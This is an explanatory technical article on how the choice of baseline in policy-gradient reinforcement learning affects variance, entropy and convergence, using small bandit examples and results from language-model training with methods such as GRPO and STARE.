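In training runs on Qwen3-4B, BASIS averaged 47.3% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after 8.3 hours, while GRPO with eight answers per prompt averaged 47.1% after 15.5 hours. These times exclude the initial sampling. When Gong and colleagues used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that treats each answer as a unit instead of correcting token by token, BASIS was 2.1 points behind the eight-answer version and 1.4 points behind the batch average, though it trained for half as many steps.

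Pan and colleagues also predict how much each token changes the expected reward. Their method, ABC, subtracts these predictions along with the prompt's value. The prediction for the current token depends on the action, so ABC also adds back that prediction's exact average effect, computed over the whole vocabulary, to keep the gradient unbiased.

In the 2010s, several papers reported that baselines that depend on the action, with a similar correction, greatly reduced variance and sped up learning. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) split the variance into its sources and measured each one on common benchmarks. They found that the learned action-dependent baselines did not reduce variance more than a baseline that depends only on the situation. They then read the published code and traced the reported gains to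 implementation choices that departed from the methods as described.

Pan and colleagues measured the variance directly at the first gradient step, using 4,096 answers. The value baseline cut it by about 30% compared with plain REINFORCE. ABC cut it further for the models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but not for the one with 1.7 billion, where the predictions were badly wrong at a few points. After 100 updates with ABC, the smallest model scored 53.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Plain REINFORCE scored 29.5%, and Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, scored 47.4% after about 6,000 updates. At 4 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO scored highest at 80.3%, followed by ABC at 78.5% and REINFORCE at 75.5%. ABC used about half as many answers as Dr. GRPO in online training, but its predictor had first been trained on 8.2 million stored answers.

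The worst failure in these experiments came from using no baseline (b = 0). In Gong and colleagues' runs with the GRPO objective and one answer per prompt, this gave an average accuracy of 19.2% on the mathematics benchmarks. On tests outside mathematics, the model averaged 60.9%, down from 68.2% before training. Noise is a plausible cause, but with rewards of 0 and 1, setting b = 0 also means that a wrong answer never produces an update. The objective matters too, since training with b = 0 reached 45.8% on the mathematics benchmarks with GSPO.

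## Which actions become more likely after a single update, and which less?

An update makes the sampled action more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The probabilities of the other actions must change to compensate, but not all in the same direction. Reinforcing a rare action can also raise the probability of another rare action that the learner didn't try. Penalising an action mainly raises the probability of whichever alternative is already the most likely.

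### The change in the logits

Writing A for the advantage r − b, we multiply the softmax score by αA to get the change in each logit:

Δz(a) = αA(1 − π(a)) for the sampled action a

Δz(c) = −αAπ(c) for every other action c

In vector form this is Δz = αA(e_a − π), where e_a has a 1 for the sampled action and 0 for the rest. A positive advantage raises the sampled action's logit and lowers all the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse.

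In the three-action problem, actions X, Y and Z have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. When the learner chooses them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, its average reward is 0.55. The table gives the changes in the logits of X, Y and Z, in that order, for an update from this point with a step size of 1.

| Sampled action | b = 0 | b = 0.55 (value baseline) | b = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (probability 0.2) | Reinforced: +0.8, −0.5, −0.3 | Reinforced: +0.36, −0.225, −0.135 | Reinforced: +0.12, −0.075, −0.045 |
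| Y (probability 0.5) | Reinforced: −0.14, +0.35, −0.21 | Reinforced: −0.03, +0.075, −0.045 | Penalised: +0.03, −0.075, +0.045 |
| Z (probability 0.3) | No change | Penalised: +0.11, +0.275, −0.385 | Penalised: +0.17, +0.425, −0.595 |
| Average | +0.09, +0.075, −0.165 | +0.09, +0.075, −0.165 | +0.09, +0.075, −0.165 |

Y's logit rises by 0.075 on average in all three columns, but the baseline b changes which samples raise it. With b = 0, it rises only when the learner samples Y. With b = 0.85, it falls when the learner samples X or Y and rises only when the learner samples Z.

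With b = 0, the learner reinforces a mediocre action every time it tries it, even when that action is worse than average. At probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, Y is slightly worse than average, and each sample of Y raises Y's logit by 0.56. The logit still falls by 0.008 per update on average, because samples of X lower it by 0.2 each and occur three times as often. A learner that happens to draw Y several times in a row becomes more likely to choose Y, and over many steps this becomes the committal behaviour described earlier.

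### From logits to probabilities

An action's logit can fall while its probability rises, because only the differences between logits matter. For small changes,

change in log π(j) ≈ Δz(j) − Σ_c π(c) Δz(c)

so an action becomes more likely if its logit does better than the policy's average. *F-GRPO* (2026) uses the same identity to show that the total probability of a group of actions can change even when none of their logits do.

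Let K be the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ_c π(c)². It is close to 1 when one action dominates, and it is 1/n when n actions are equally likely. Putting the logit changes into the identity gives

- αA(1 − 2π(a) + K) for the sampled action a
- αA(K − π(a) − π(j)) for any other action j

The bracket for the sampled action is the squared length of its score, so it can't be negative, and the action's probability rises when the advantage is positive and falls when it is negative. The bracket for an unsampled action can have either sign, so that action's probability can move in either direction.

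Suppose a softmax policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the learner samples the second action with an advantage of 1 and a step size of 0.1. The sum of the squared probabilities, K, is 0.815. To first order, the third action's probability changes by 0.1 × 0.05 × (0.815 − 0.05 − 0.05) ≈ 0.0036, so that action becomes more likely even though it wasn't sampled.

| | First action | Second action (sampled) | Third action |
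|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit | −0.09 | +0.095 | −0.005 |
| Probability before | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Probability after | 0.887 | 0.059 | 0.054 |

The third action became more likely even though the learner never tried it and its logit fell. The first action's logit fell much further, so some of that action's probability shifted to the third.

Under a positive advantage, an unsampled token j becomes more likely when π(a) + π(j) is less than K, as *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) states. This contradicts the common claim that a positive advantage makes every unsampled action less likely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes that claim for language models. It correctly derives that the logits of unsampled tokens fall, but then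 treats a falling logit as a falling probability.

The exception requires a fairly concentrated policy and two actions that are both unlikely. It never occurs with only two actions, because their probabilities add up to 1 and K is at most 1. It also never occurs when all actions are equally likely. The most likely action always loses probability when the learner reinforces another action, because the largest probability is never smaller than K, as YSS and colleagues prove.

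The common statement would be true if the update moved only the sampled logit. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising a single logit lowers every other probability by the same percentage. In the example, raising the second logit alone by 0.095 would cut the other two probabilities by about half a percent each. But the real update also lowers the first logit by 0.09, which raises the third action's probability by far more than that.

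These formulas treat each logit as a separate parameter, but in a language model the logits share weights, so an update for one token also shifts the logits at other positions and for other prompts. The formulas are also first-order approximations. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026), which analyses the same kind of update for a model learning from a teacher, notes that a probability may still change when its first-order term is zero.

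### Where the probability goes after a penalty

When the advantage is negative, the sign of every change reverses. In the three-action problem with b = 0.85, sampling Z gives an advantage of −0.85. With a step size of 0.1, Z's probability falls from 0.300 to 0.280, while Y's rises from 0.500 to 0.518 and X's from 0.200 to only 0.202.

So about nine-tenths of the freed probability goes to Y, although X is the better action. The penalty shows that Z was bad but not which alternative is good, and the split depends only on the current policy. Y was two and a half times as likely as X and gained about nine times as much, because its higher probability makes its logit rise more and also makes a given rise in the logit add more probability.

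*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when a language model receives a negative update on a token other than its most likely one, the most likely token's logit increases the most. The paper calls this a squeeze effect.

Penalising an action shifts probability toward the most likely action, and this effect is stronger when the penalised action is rare. With three actions at probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, penalising the second with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 0.1 lowers it to 0.042. The third also falls, to 0.047, although its logit rises slightly. The first rises to 0.911, gaining all the probability the second lost and some of the third's.

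Penalising the most probable action has the opposite effect, but a much weaker one. If the learner samples the first action instead, with the same advantage and step size, that action's probability falls only to 0.8986, and the probabilities of the other two rise by equal amounts.

### How the sign of the advantage moves entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are:

H = −Σ_c π(c) log π(c)

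With natural logarithms, entropy is 1.10 for three equally likely actions, 0.39 for three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and zero for a policy that always picks the same action. A language model has an entropy for each token it writes, and researchers watch the average closely. If the average falls to nearly zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time and has little left to learn from.

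After one update on action a, entropy changes to first order by

ΔH ≈ −αA Φ(a)

Φ(a) = π(a)(H + log π(a)) − Σ_c π(c)²(H + log π(c))

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, and Wang and colleagues both derive this formula. Φ is positive for likely actions and negative for unlikely ones. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, prove that whenever the policy is neither uniform nor certain, there is exactly one probability at which Φ changes sign. That gives four cases:

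| | Likely action | Unlikely action |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The baseline sets the sign of the advantage, so it also determines whether a given sample raises or lowers entropy. In the three-action problem at probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the first-order changes per unit of step size are:

| Sampled action | b = 0 | b = 0.55 | b = 0.85 |
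|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.161 | +0.073 | +0.024 |
| Y | −0.086 | −0.018 | +0.018 |
| Z | 0 | −0.054 | −0.083 |
| Average | −0.011 | −0.011 | −0.011 |

Sampling Y lowers entropy under the first two baselines and raises it under the third, but the average change over sampled actions is the same for all three. Luo et al. and Wang et al. prove that Φ, like the score, averages to zero when the actions are sampled from the policy itself. Subtracting b from every reward therefore does not change the average first-order change in entropy, which equals −α Cov(r, Φ). On average, entropy falls when the actions that the policy already favours tend to earn higher rewards, and it rises when the rare ones do.

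This weakens a popular explanation of why entropy collapses in language-model training. Jin and colleagues argue that a model's choices narrow because it samples likely tokens most often and so reinforces them most often, and Luo and colleagues give a similar account. Frequency alone can't produce the effect. At probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, reinforcing the first action lowers entropy by 0.039 per unit of step size, while reinforcing either of the others raises it by 0.351. Each rare action has nine times the effect, but the two together are sampled a ninth as often, so the expected changes would cancel exactly if every action earned the same reward. For entropy to decline to first order, the likely tokens must also be better rewarded.

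The cancellation holds only for small steps. With a step size of 1, the actual average changes in the three-action problem are −0.054 with b = 0, −0.026 with b = 0.55 and −0.033 with b = 0.85. The baseline affects the second-order terms, which grow with the square of the step size and can accumulate over thousands of updates.

### Measurements on language models

Zhang and colleagues compared the first-order formula's predictions with measured changes in token entropy between consecutive training steps and found that they agreed fairly closely. A small share of the updates produced much of the total effect. When they used only the updates predicted to raise entropy, the model kept exploring but earned less reward. Using only the updates predicted to lower entropy improved reward early, but entropy then fell quickly and the model stopped exploring.

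YSS and colleagues tested the four cases separately by keeping the updates from only one case in each training run. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They counted a token as likely if its probability was at least K.

| Updates kept | Entropy | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage, likely token | Fell | Trained stably but soon stopped improving |
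| Positive advantage, unlikely token | Rose | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
| Negative advantage, likely token | Rose | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
| Negative advantage, unlikely token | Fell | Often improved at first, then collapsed into confident, repetitive text |

Entropy moved in the same four directions in Qwen3-4B, but it did not collapse immediately in the last case. YSS and colleagues suggest that this model's lower entropy may be the reason.

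K is only an approximate boundary between likely and unlikely. YSS and colleagues give the example of three tokens with probabilities 0.14, 0.46 and 0.40. The third counts as likely because it exceeds K, which is about 0.391, but reinforcing it slightly raises entropy. They consider such cases rare in practice. A more important limitation is that each run used only one of the four kinds of update, so the effects that normally offset it were missing. The experiment therefore confirms the direction of each kind of update's effect, but not the size of the net effect in ordinary training.

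Luo and colleagues measured how closely the pushes balance. They trained on-policy, with one gradient step per batch of answers, which matches the theory better. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an improved version of GRPO drove entropy almost to zero within 1,000 steps, and accuracy on the AIME competition problems stopped rising at about the same time. They then took the answers with positive advantages and multiplied the advantages of the least probable 10% of tokens by a constant W.

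| W | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | Collapsed |
| 1.01 | Declined more slowly |
| 1.05 and above | Grew steadily |
| 2 and above | Diverged |

Giving 5% more weight to a small minority of tokens was enough to turn entropy collapse into entropy growth. The identity for Φ explains this sensitivity, because most of the positive and negative effects cancel in ordinary training and leave only a small remainder. The method picks tokens by their rank in the batch, which approximates the exact boundary and takes less computation than calculating it at every position. About 60% of the chosen tokens were on the entropy-raising side of the boundary early in training, and about 95% were later.

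Unlike a valid baseline, W also changes the average update, because it depends on which token the model sampled.

STARE, the full method, sets W to 1.1 and applies it only while average entropy is below 0.3. After 4,000 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.2% on AIME 2024 and 23.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 37.1% and 17.7% for the improved GRPO, a gain of about two problems in each competition. The 32-billion-parameter model gained about five percentage points on each. Luo and colleagues also adjusted the weight of each of the four cases separately, strengthening the updates that raise entropy or weakening those that lower it. All four adjustments prevented the collapse, and their AIME 2024 scores ranged from 39.6% to 44.2%.

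Jin and colleagues split the updates by the sign of the advantage alone, again using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives the entropy they reported for each run.

| Training | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Only tokens with positive or zero advantage | 0.015 |
| Only tokens with negative or zero advantage | 0.884 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 |

One study concludes that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. In its experiments, keeping only the positive advantages affects entropy very differently from keeping only the negative ones, but the first-order theory of on-policy training doesn't predict this difference. With rewards of 0 and 1, keeping only the positive advantages is roughly equivalent to setting the baseline b to 0, and keeping only the negative ones to setting it to 1, apart from a scaling factor for each prompt.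 Both choices should therefore push average entropy in the same direction on any given prompt.

The gap must therefore come from something the theory leaves out, such as the second-order terms or the reuse of old samples. The two single-sign runs appear to have used four updates per batch, like the main GRPO run. After the first update, the answers no longer come from the policy being updated, so Φ need not average to zero. GRPO's clipping rule also discards some updates on tokens whose probabilities have already moved too far. With both signs of advantage present, raising the number of updates per batch from one to four alone lowered GRPO's entropy from 0.118 to 0.018.

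## Can two baselines with the same average and the same noise lead to different policies?

Yes, they can. In simulations on the three-action problem, some learners with a baseline half a unit below b*, the least noisy baseline, ended up choosing Y, the second-best action. All the learners with a baseline half a unit above b* ended up choosing X. With a low baseline, a few unlucky draws can make further unlucky draws more likely.

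### The natural policy gradient

Most of the evidence concerns the natural policy gradient. Equal steps in a logit can change the policy by very different amounts, and the natural gradient corrects for this. In the two-action problem, raising θ by 0.1 raises p by about 0.025 at p = 0.5 but by only 0.001 at p = 0.99. The Fisher information, defined as the average squared score, measures this sensitivity. Here it equals p(1 − p), and the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by it. (With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and the learner multiplies the gradient by its inverse.) The ordinary gradient is also p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is 1 at every policy, and the exact update always raises θ by α.

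For a softmax policy with a separate logit for each action, the update from one sample is

Δz(a) = α (r(a) − b) / π(a)

for the sampled action a, and the other logits stay where they are. An action with probability 0.01 therefore moves its logit 100 times as far as its advantage alone would. The baseline still drops out of the average. The logit of action a changes on average by α(r(a) − b), and subtracting αb from every logit leaves the policy unchanged.

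*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) explains why the natural gradient is appealing. With exact gradients, it shrinks the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward exponentially, whereas the ordinary gradient shrinks it only in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The paper also notes that researchers often interpret TRPO and PPO, two widely used algorithms, as versions of the natural gradient. With sampled gradients, however, the ordinary gradient still converges to the best action, but if every reward is positive, the natural gradient without a baseline can settle on any action.

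### Equal noise, opposite updates

As with the ordinary gradient, the baselines b* − ε and b* + ε are equally noisy for any offset ε, but b* now weights each reward by the squared length of the natural update. For a softmax bandit that gives

b* = Σ_a (r(a)/π(a)) / Σ_a (1/π(a))

In the two-action problem, b* is still 1 − p. With a step size of 1, the baseline b* + ε changes θ by 1 − ε/p after B and by 1 + ε/(1 − p) after A. At p = 0.2, this gives:

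| Baseline | Change in θ after B (probability 0.2) | Change in θ after A (probability 0.8) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b* − 0.5 = 0.3 | +3.5 | +0.375 | 1 | 1.56 |
| b* = 0.8 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| b* + 0.5 = 1.3 | −1.5 | +1.625 | 1 | 1.56 |

Changing the sign of ε reverses every deviation from the mean, so the mean and variance stay the same. But the learner with the lower baseline jumps towards B whenever it picks B. The learner with the higher baseline moves away from B whenever it picks B and towards B whenever it picks A.

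*Beyond variance reduction* uses this design to rule out noise as the explanation for any difference between runs. The noise matches only while the two learners have the same policy. After the first update their policies differ, and so does their noise, but the difference in noise results from the baseline's effect on the policy, so it can't have caused the policies to diverge in the first place.

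### Fifteen runs with each baseline

The experiments in *Beyond variance reduction* used the three-action problem, in which actions X, Y and Z give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner started with a policy that heavily favored the worst action, choosing X, Y and Z with probabilities of about 0.006, 0.12 and 0.88. Each run used a step size of 0.025, and each baseline had 15 runs.

To help explain the results, the last column of the table gives Y's calculated advantage once a learner chooses Y 98% of the time and X and Z 1% each.

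| Baseline | Outcome of the runs | Y's advantage when Y dominates |
|---|---|---|
| b* − 0.5 | Quickly settled on one action, in some runs Y | +0.70 |
| b* | Some runs settled on Y | +0.20 |
| b* + 0.5 | All reached X, though sometimes more slowly | −0.30 |
| Value baseline | All reached X, but slowly | +0.004 |

Once a learner has drifted towards Y, a baseline of b* − 0.5 makes it reinforce Y strongly on almost every draw, while b* + 0.5 makes it penalise Y on almost every draw and move away from it again. The first pattern is the committal behaviour described earlier, and *Beyond variance reduction* calls the second non-committal. A non-committal learner becomes less likely to repeat the action it has just taken, which slows convergence but makes it harder to get stuck.

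The starting policy matters a great deal. In a second set of experiments with 40 runs per baseline, fewer learners failed when the initial action probabilities were closer to equal. When all three actions began equally likely, b* and the value baseline both did very well. Some runs with b* − 0.5 still failed, and all runs with b* + 0.5 identified X but earned less consistent rewards. The baseline also had less effect at smaller step sizes.

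### How a learner can choose the wrong action for ever

The clearest proof that learning can fail permanently uses the two-action problem with a fixed baseline of b = −1. The advantage is 2 for the right action, B, and 1 for the wrong action, A. Each draw of A lowers θ by α/(1 − p), so A becomes more likely every time the learner chooses it.

Suppose the learner starts at p = 0.5 with a step size of 1 and draws A every time.

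| Round | Chance of drawing A in this round | Chance that every draw so far was A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.416 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.413 |

The last column falls towards 0.412 and stops there. So about 41% of such learners never draw B at all, however long they train.

An endless run of draws of A can have a positive probability, even though that probability is a product of infinitely many numbers below 1, because the factors approach 1 quickly enough. If each factor were 0.99, the product would be zero. The product is positive exactly when the chances of drawing B, added up over all rounds, have a finite total. Along this path, each draw of A lowers θ by at least a fixed amount, so the chance of B falls by at least a fixed percentage per round and the total is finite. If the chance of B fell only as 1/t, the total would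 grow without limit, and the learner would be certain to draw B eventually.

*Beyond variance reduction* proves by a similar argument that, for any fixed negative baseline and any constant step size, the learner has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. In simulations with b = −1, 5%, 14% and 22% of learners settled on A within 200 steps at three increasing step sizes. The step size has a strong effect because larger steps make the chance of B fall faster. Starting from p = 0.5, the probability of never drawing B is about 41% with a step size of 1 and about 0.2% with a step size of 0.1.

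A baseline strictly between 0 and 1 removes the danger in this problem. It makes the advantage positive for B and negative for A, so drawing either one raises θ.

### Two thresholds

A fixed negative baseline also has more noise than b*, so the proof above doesn't separate the effect of the sign from the effect of the noise. A second result in *Beyond variance reduction* separates them by using the baseline b* + ε, which changes with the policy.

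| Offset ε | Draw of A | Draw of B | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Always lowers θ | Always raises θ | May settle on A for ever |
| Between −1 and 0 | Raises θ if p is below 1 + ε, lowers it if p is above | Always raises θ | Converges to B |
| 0 | Raises θ by α | Raises θ by α | Converges to B |
| Between 0 and 1 | Always raises θ | Lowers θ if p is below ε, raises it if p is above | Converges to B |
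| 1 or more | Always raises θ | Always lowers θ | θ passes every level at some point but need not stay there |

Offsets of −1.5 and +1.5 produce the same noise at any given policy. But the learner can get stuck at A with −1.5, while with +1.5 it always moves back towards B, though it may never settle there.

Even between the thresholds, convergence can involve large setbacks. With ε = −0.5 and a step size of 1, drawing A at p = 0.99 lowers θ by 49, and the learner then takes around 90 rounds to recover. It always recovers because draws of both A and B raise θ while p is below 0.5. Each recovery gives the learner another chance to draw B forever, and with unlimited chances it eventually does.

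The case ε = −1 remains open. Some simulated learners seemed to get stuck near p = 0, but the paper does not prove that they stay there.

### When the least noisy baseline fails

In the two-action problem, b* always leads to the optimal policy because it makes both updates equal. With three actions, b* can lead to a suboptimal policy even when a noisier baseline leads to the optimal one.

If X, Y and Z start equally likely, b* is 0.57 and Y's advantage is 0.13, so drawing Y reinforces it. As Y becomes more likely, b* falls towards 0.5, the average of the rewards for X and Z, and Y's advantage rises towards 0.2. Each further draw of Y therefore raises its logit by at least a fixed amount. During a run of Y, the chance of drawing anything else falls geometrically, so the run has a positive probability of never ending.

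Now suppose the baseline is a number between Y's reward and X's, such as 0.85, which *Beyond variance reduction* calls a gap baseline. Drawing X makes X more likely, and drawing Y or Z makes that action less likely, which also helps X. Every possible update goes in the right direction, and the learner converges to X with probability 1 despite the extra noise.

The theorem shows that the least noisy baseline can fail, but not that it often does. Starting from equal probabilities with a step size of 1, the chance of drawing Y in every round is about 0.5%. At the experiments' step size of 0.025, that chance is far too small to matter, which fits the good results for b* from equal probabilities. The failures in the simulations came from the lopsided start, where X has a probability of only 0.006 and the learner has plenty of time to drift towards Y before it finds X.

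A gap baseline is impractical because choosing one requires knowing the two highest rewards in advance. Mei and colleagues call it an oracle baseline for this reason. If a guess puts b above the best reward, every draw makes the sampled action less likely, and the policy keeps changing without ever converging.

### A test with four rooms

To see whether the pattern extends beyond bandits, *Beyond variance reduction* also tested a learner that moves around a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The learner starts in one room. The two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room contains a goal worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three goals are worth about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.87 from the start, so the learner does best by passing through an adjacent room to reach the farthest goal.

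Each position on the grid had its own b*, and the experiment shifted all of them up or down by the same ε. On average over 50 runs, policies trained with lower baselines lost entropy faster and tended to get stuck at lower returns. At ε = −1, the learner settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines gave higher returns and more varied behaviour, but those learners didn't fully converge to the best route.

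These runs used the natural gradient. With the ordinary gradient, baselines with offsets +ε and −ε gave similar results. The paper suggests that a fixed offset was badly matched to this task, where the learner's advantages ranged from about 0.001 to 0.1. When the offsets were scaled to the size of the advantages, the results did differ. Higher baselines again preserved more entropy, but this time they led to less reward, so more exploration doesn't always increase reward within a fixed training time.

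### How the value baseline avoids getting stuck

With the value baseline, the learner reached X in every three-action run, even though that baseline is often below Y's reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* attributes this to the aggressiveness of the update, which is how strongly the learner reacts when it draws the same action many times in a row.

Mei and colleagues had already defined a measure of this, the committal rate. If the learner draws the same action at every step and the combined probability of all the other actions falls as 1/t^κ, that action's committal rate is κ. The learner can be certain of reaching the best action only if κ is at most 1 for every worse action, because with a faster decline, the learner has a positive probability of drawing that worse action forever. The natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate because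 the decline is exponential.

The table shows how much the baseline changes this in the three-action problem, for a learner that starts with equal probabilities, uses a step size of 1 and draws only Y.

| | No baseline | b* | Value baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another action after 10 draws of Y | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Chance of another action after 100 draws of Y | About 10⁻³¹ | About 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.046 |
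| Chance of drawing Y for ever | 22% | 0.5% | 0 |

Without a baseline, Y's advantage is 0.7 on every draw, so its logit rises by at least 0.7 each time. With the value baseline, Y's advantage in this example is exactly 0.2 × (1 − π(Y)), which shrinks as Y becomes more likely and the policy's average reward approaches 0.7. Y's logit then grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws, t, and the chance of drawing another action falls roughly as 5/t, which is slow enough to guarantee that the learner eventually draws one.

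When it does, the natural gradient's large steps on rare actions help it. After 100 draws of Y, X has a probability of 0.023 and an advantage of 0.31. One draw of X raises its logit by more than 13, which makes X almost certain to be drawn again. If the learner draws Z first, Z's probability falls to nearly zero. The average reward then rises slightly above 0.7, so Y's advantage becomes negative and further draws of Y lower its probability.

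With noise-free rewards, an update with the value baseline also never lowers the policy's average reward. The natural update changes only the sampled action's logit, so the other actions keep their relative proportions. It makes the sampled action more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below, and either change raises the average.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* uses these two properties to prove that the natural gradient with the value baseline converges to the best action with probability 1, and that the expected gap in reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t. Noise reduction can't explain this, because the variance of the natural gradient grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty, with or without the value baseline. It grows because each sampled advantage is divided by the action's probability. When X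 and Z are both very rare, the value baseline removes only about two-fifths of the variance.

A rate of 1/t may be close to the best available. Mei and colleagues prove a trade-off for a broad class of methods that respond to repeated draws of the best action no faster than to repeated draws of some worse one. Such a method either is certain to converge to the best action, but no faster than 1/t, or has a chance of converging faster but also a chance of failing. A gap baseline avoids the trade-off because it reinforces only the best action, and it is certain to converge at an exponential rate.

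The guarantee also gives little indication of how long learning takes. The constant in the bound depends on the lowest probability that the best action reaches, which can be tiny. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action had an average reward of 0.97, the second-best had 0.95, and the learner began by choosing the second-best 88% of the time. It took about 8 million updates to move away from the second-best action.

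### Direction or speed?

In both explanations, the problem comes from on-policy sampling, and variance is not the deciding factor. They differ on what makes a baseline safe. *Beyond variance reduction* emphasises the direction of the updates, particularly whether the baseline is above or below the second-best reward, while *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* emphasises how quickly the updates add up.

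The two tests give different results for the value baseline. At the start of the three-action runs, the average reward was about 0.09, while b* was 0.98. A draw of Y therefore reinforced Y, so the learner was in danger by the direction test. *Beyond variance reduction* explains the value baseline's success by its tendency to exceed b* as the learner improves. That is clearly false at this starting point, though it may be true later in training. The speed test explains the success better, because it allows Y's advantage to stay positive the whole time, provided that it shrinks fast enough.

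A low committal rate isn't sufficient either. A learner that never updates has a committal rate of zero and never improves, and Mei and colleagues give the wandering learner with an excessive baseline as another example. A low rate keeps the learner from committing to a bad action, but something else has to move it towards the best one. With the value baseline, this progress comes from the guarantee that no update lowers the average reward when rewards are noise-free. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* claims that controlling aggressiveness is both necessary and sufficient, which holds for the method it analyses but not for every baseline.

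### How far the results reach

These proofs concern small problems where each action in each situation has its own logit. In a neural network the logits share weights, and the natural gradient no longer reduces to dividing by π(a). The link to PPO and TRPO is an interpretation, and no theorem here covers those algorithms as people run them on large models. Still, Mei and colleagues suggest that a real chance of failure would explain why reinforcement learning results vary so much with the random seed, and why it helps to run several copies and keep the best. If a fifth of runs fail, five independent runs all fail only about 0.03% of the time.

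The value baseline in the convergence theorem is the policy's true average reward, which a real learner has to estimate. The theorem for bandits with noisy rewards also sets the step size in proportion to π(a) and to the distance between the sampled action's true mean reward and the policy's average. The factor π(a) cancels the division by π(a) that defines the natural update, so this theorem covers a much gentler algorithm, which also requires information a learner doesn't have.

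By contrast, the ordinary gradient eventually converges to the best action in bandits at any constant step size, as *Small steps no more* (2025) shows. A badly chosen baseline can still slow it down. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) found this with a running average of past rewards after a bad start.

### Sampling every action often enough

A learner can also avoid getting stuck on a worse action without changing its baseline. *Beyond variance reduction* proves that the natural gradient converges to the best action with any bounded baseline if the learner draws its actions from a separate distribution that keeps trying all of them. The update then divides the advantage by the action's probability under that distribution instead of by π(a), which keeps the average update correct. The lowest sampling probability may shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√t.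 A simple way to meet this condition is to follow the policy 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise.

In the two-action problem with b = −1, suppose the learner draws A and B equally often, whatever its policy. With a step size of 1, a draw of B raises θ by 4 and a draw of A lowers it by 2, so the average change is still +1, as it was under on-policy sampling. But a draw of A no longer makes the next draw of A more likely, so runs of A end as quickly as runs of heads in fair coin tosses, and θ drifts upwards without limit.

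The method is somewhat inefficient because the learner keeps sampling actions already found to be bad. The method can also add noise. In the three-action problem, sampling half the time from the policy and half the time at random gave noisier ordinary gradients than on-policy sampling when the policy was close to uniform. But near the corners, where one action dominates and a learner is most likely to get stuck, this mixture reduced the noise far more than the best baseline could.

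## Do different baselines end at the same policy if training runs long enough?

Different baselines lead to the same policy under the ordinary softmax gradient, at least in problems small enough to give every action its own logit. The learner converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, provided that the baseline stays within fixed limits and doesn't depend on the action just taken. However, the proofs give no bound on how long this takes, and the choice of baseline can change the time greatly.

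### Why the ordinary gradient doesn't get stuck

In the two-action problem with b = −1, the natural gradient can settle on the wrong action, A, because each draw of A lowers θ by at least the step size. Under the ordinary gradient, the score after A is −p, so with a step size of 1 a draw of A lowers θ by only p, which shrinks as the right action, B, becomes rarer.

The table follows a learner that starts at p = 0.5 and draws A every time.

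| Draws of A in a row | Ordinary gradient: chance of B on the next draw | Ordinary gradient: chance of such a run | Natural gradient: chance of B on the next draw | Natural gradient: chance of such a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.094 | 6.6% | 0.00001 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.6% | About 10⁻⁴⁴ | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.06% | About 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 41% |

Under the ordinary gradient, the chance of drawing B after t draws of A is about 1/t. This is a committal rate of exactly 1, the highest rate at which B is still certain to be drawn eventually.

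Drawing B then raises θ by more than the run lowered it. At p = 0.01, a learner draws B once in 100 rounds on average, which raises θ by 1.98. The other 99 draws lower it by 0.01 each, so θ rises by about 0.99 overall.

The noise also shrinks as the average update shrinks. In this problem the variance equals the average update times (1 − p − b)², so with b = −1 it is at most four times the average update. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* proves a general property of this kind and uses it to show that the learner doesn't need a shrinking step size to control the noise. *Beyond variance reduction* contrasts this with the unlimited variance of the natural gradient and proves a convergence result for the ordinary gradient.

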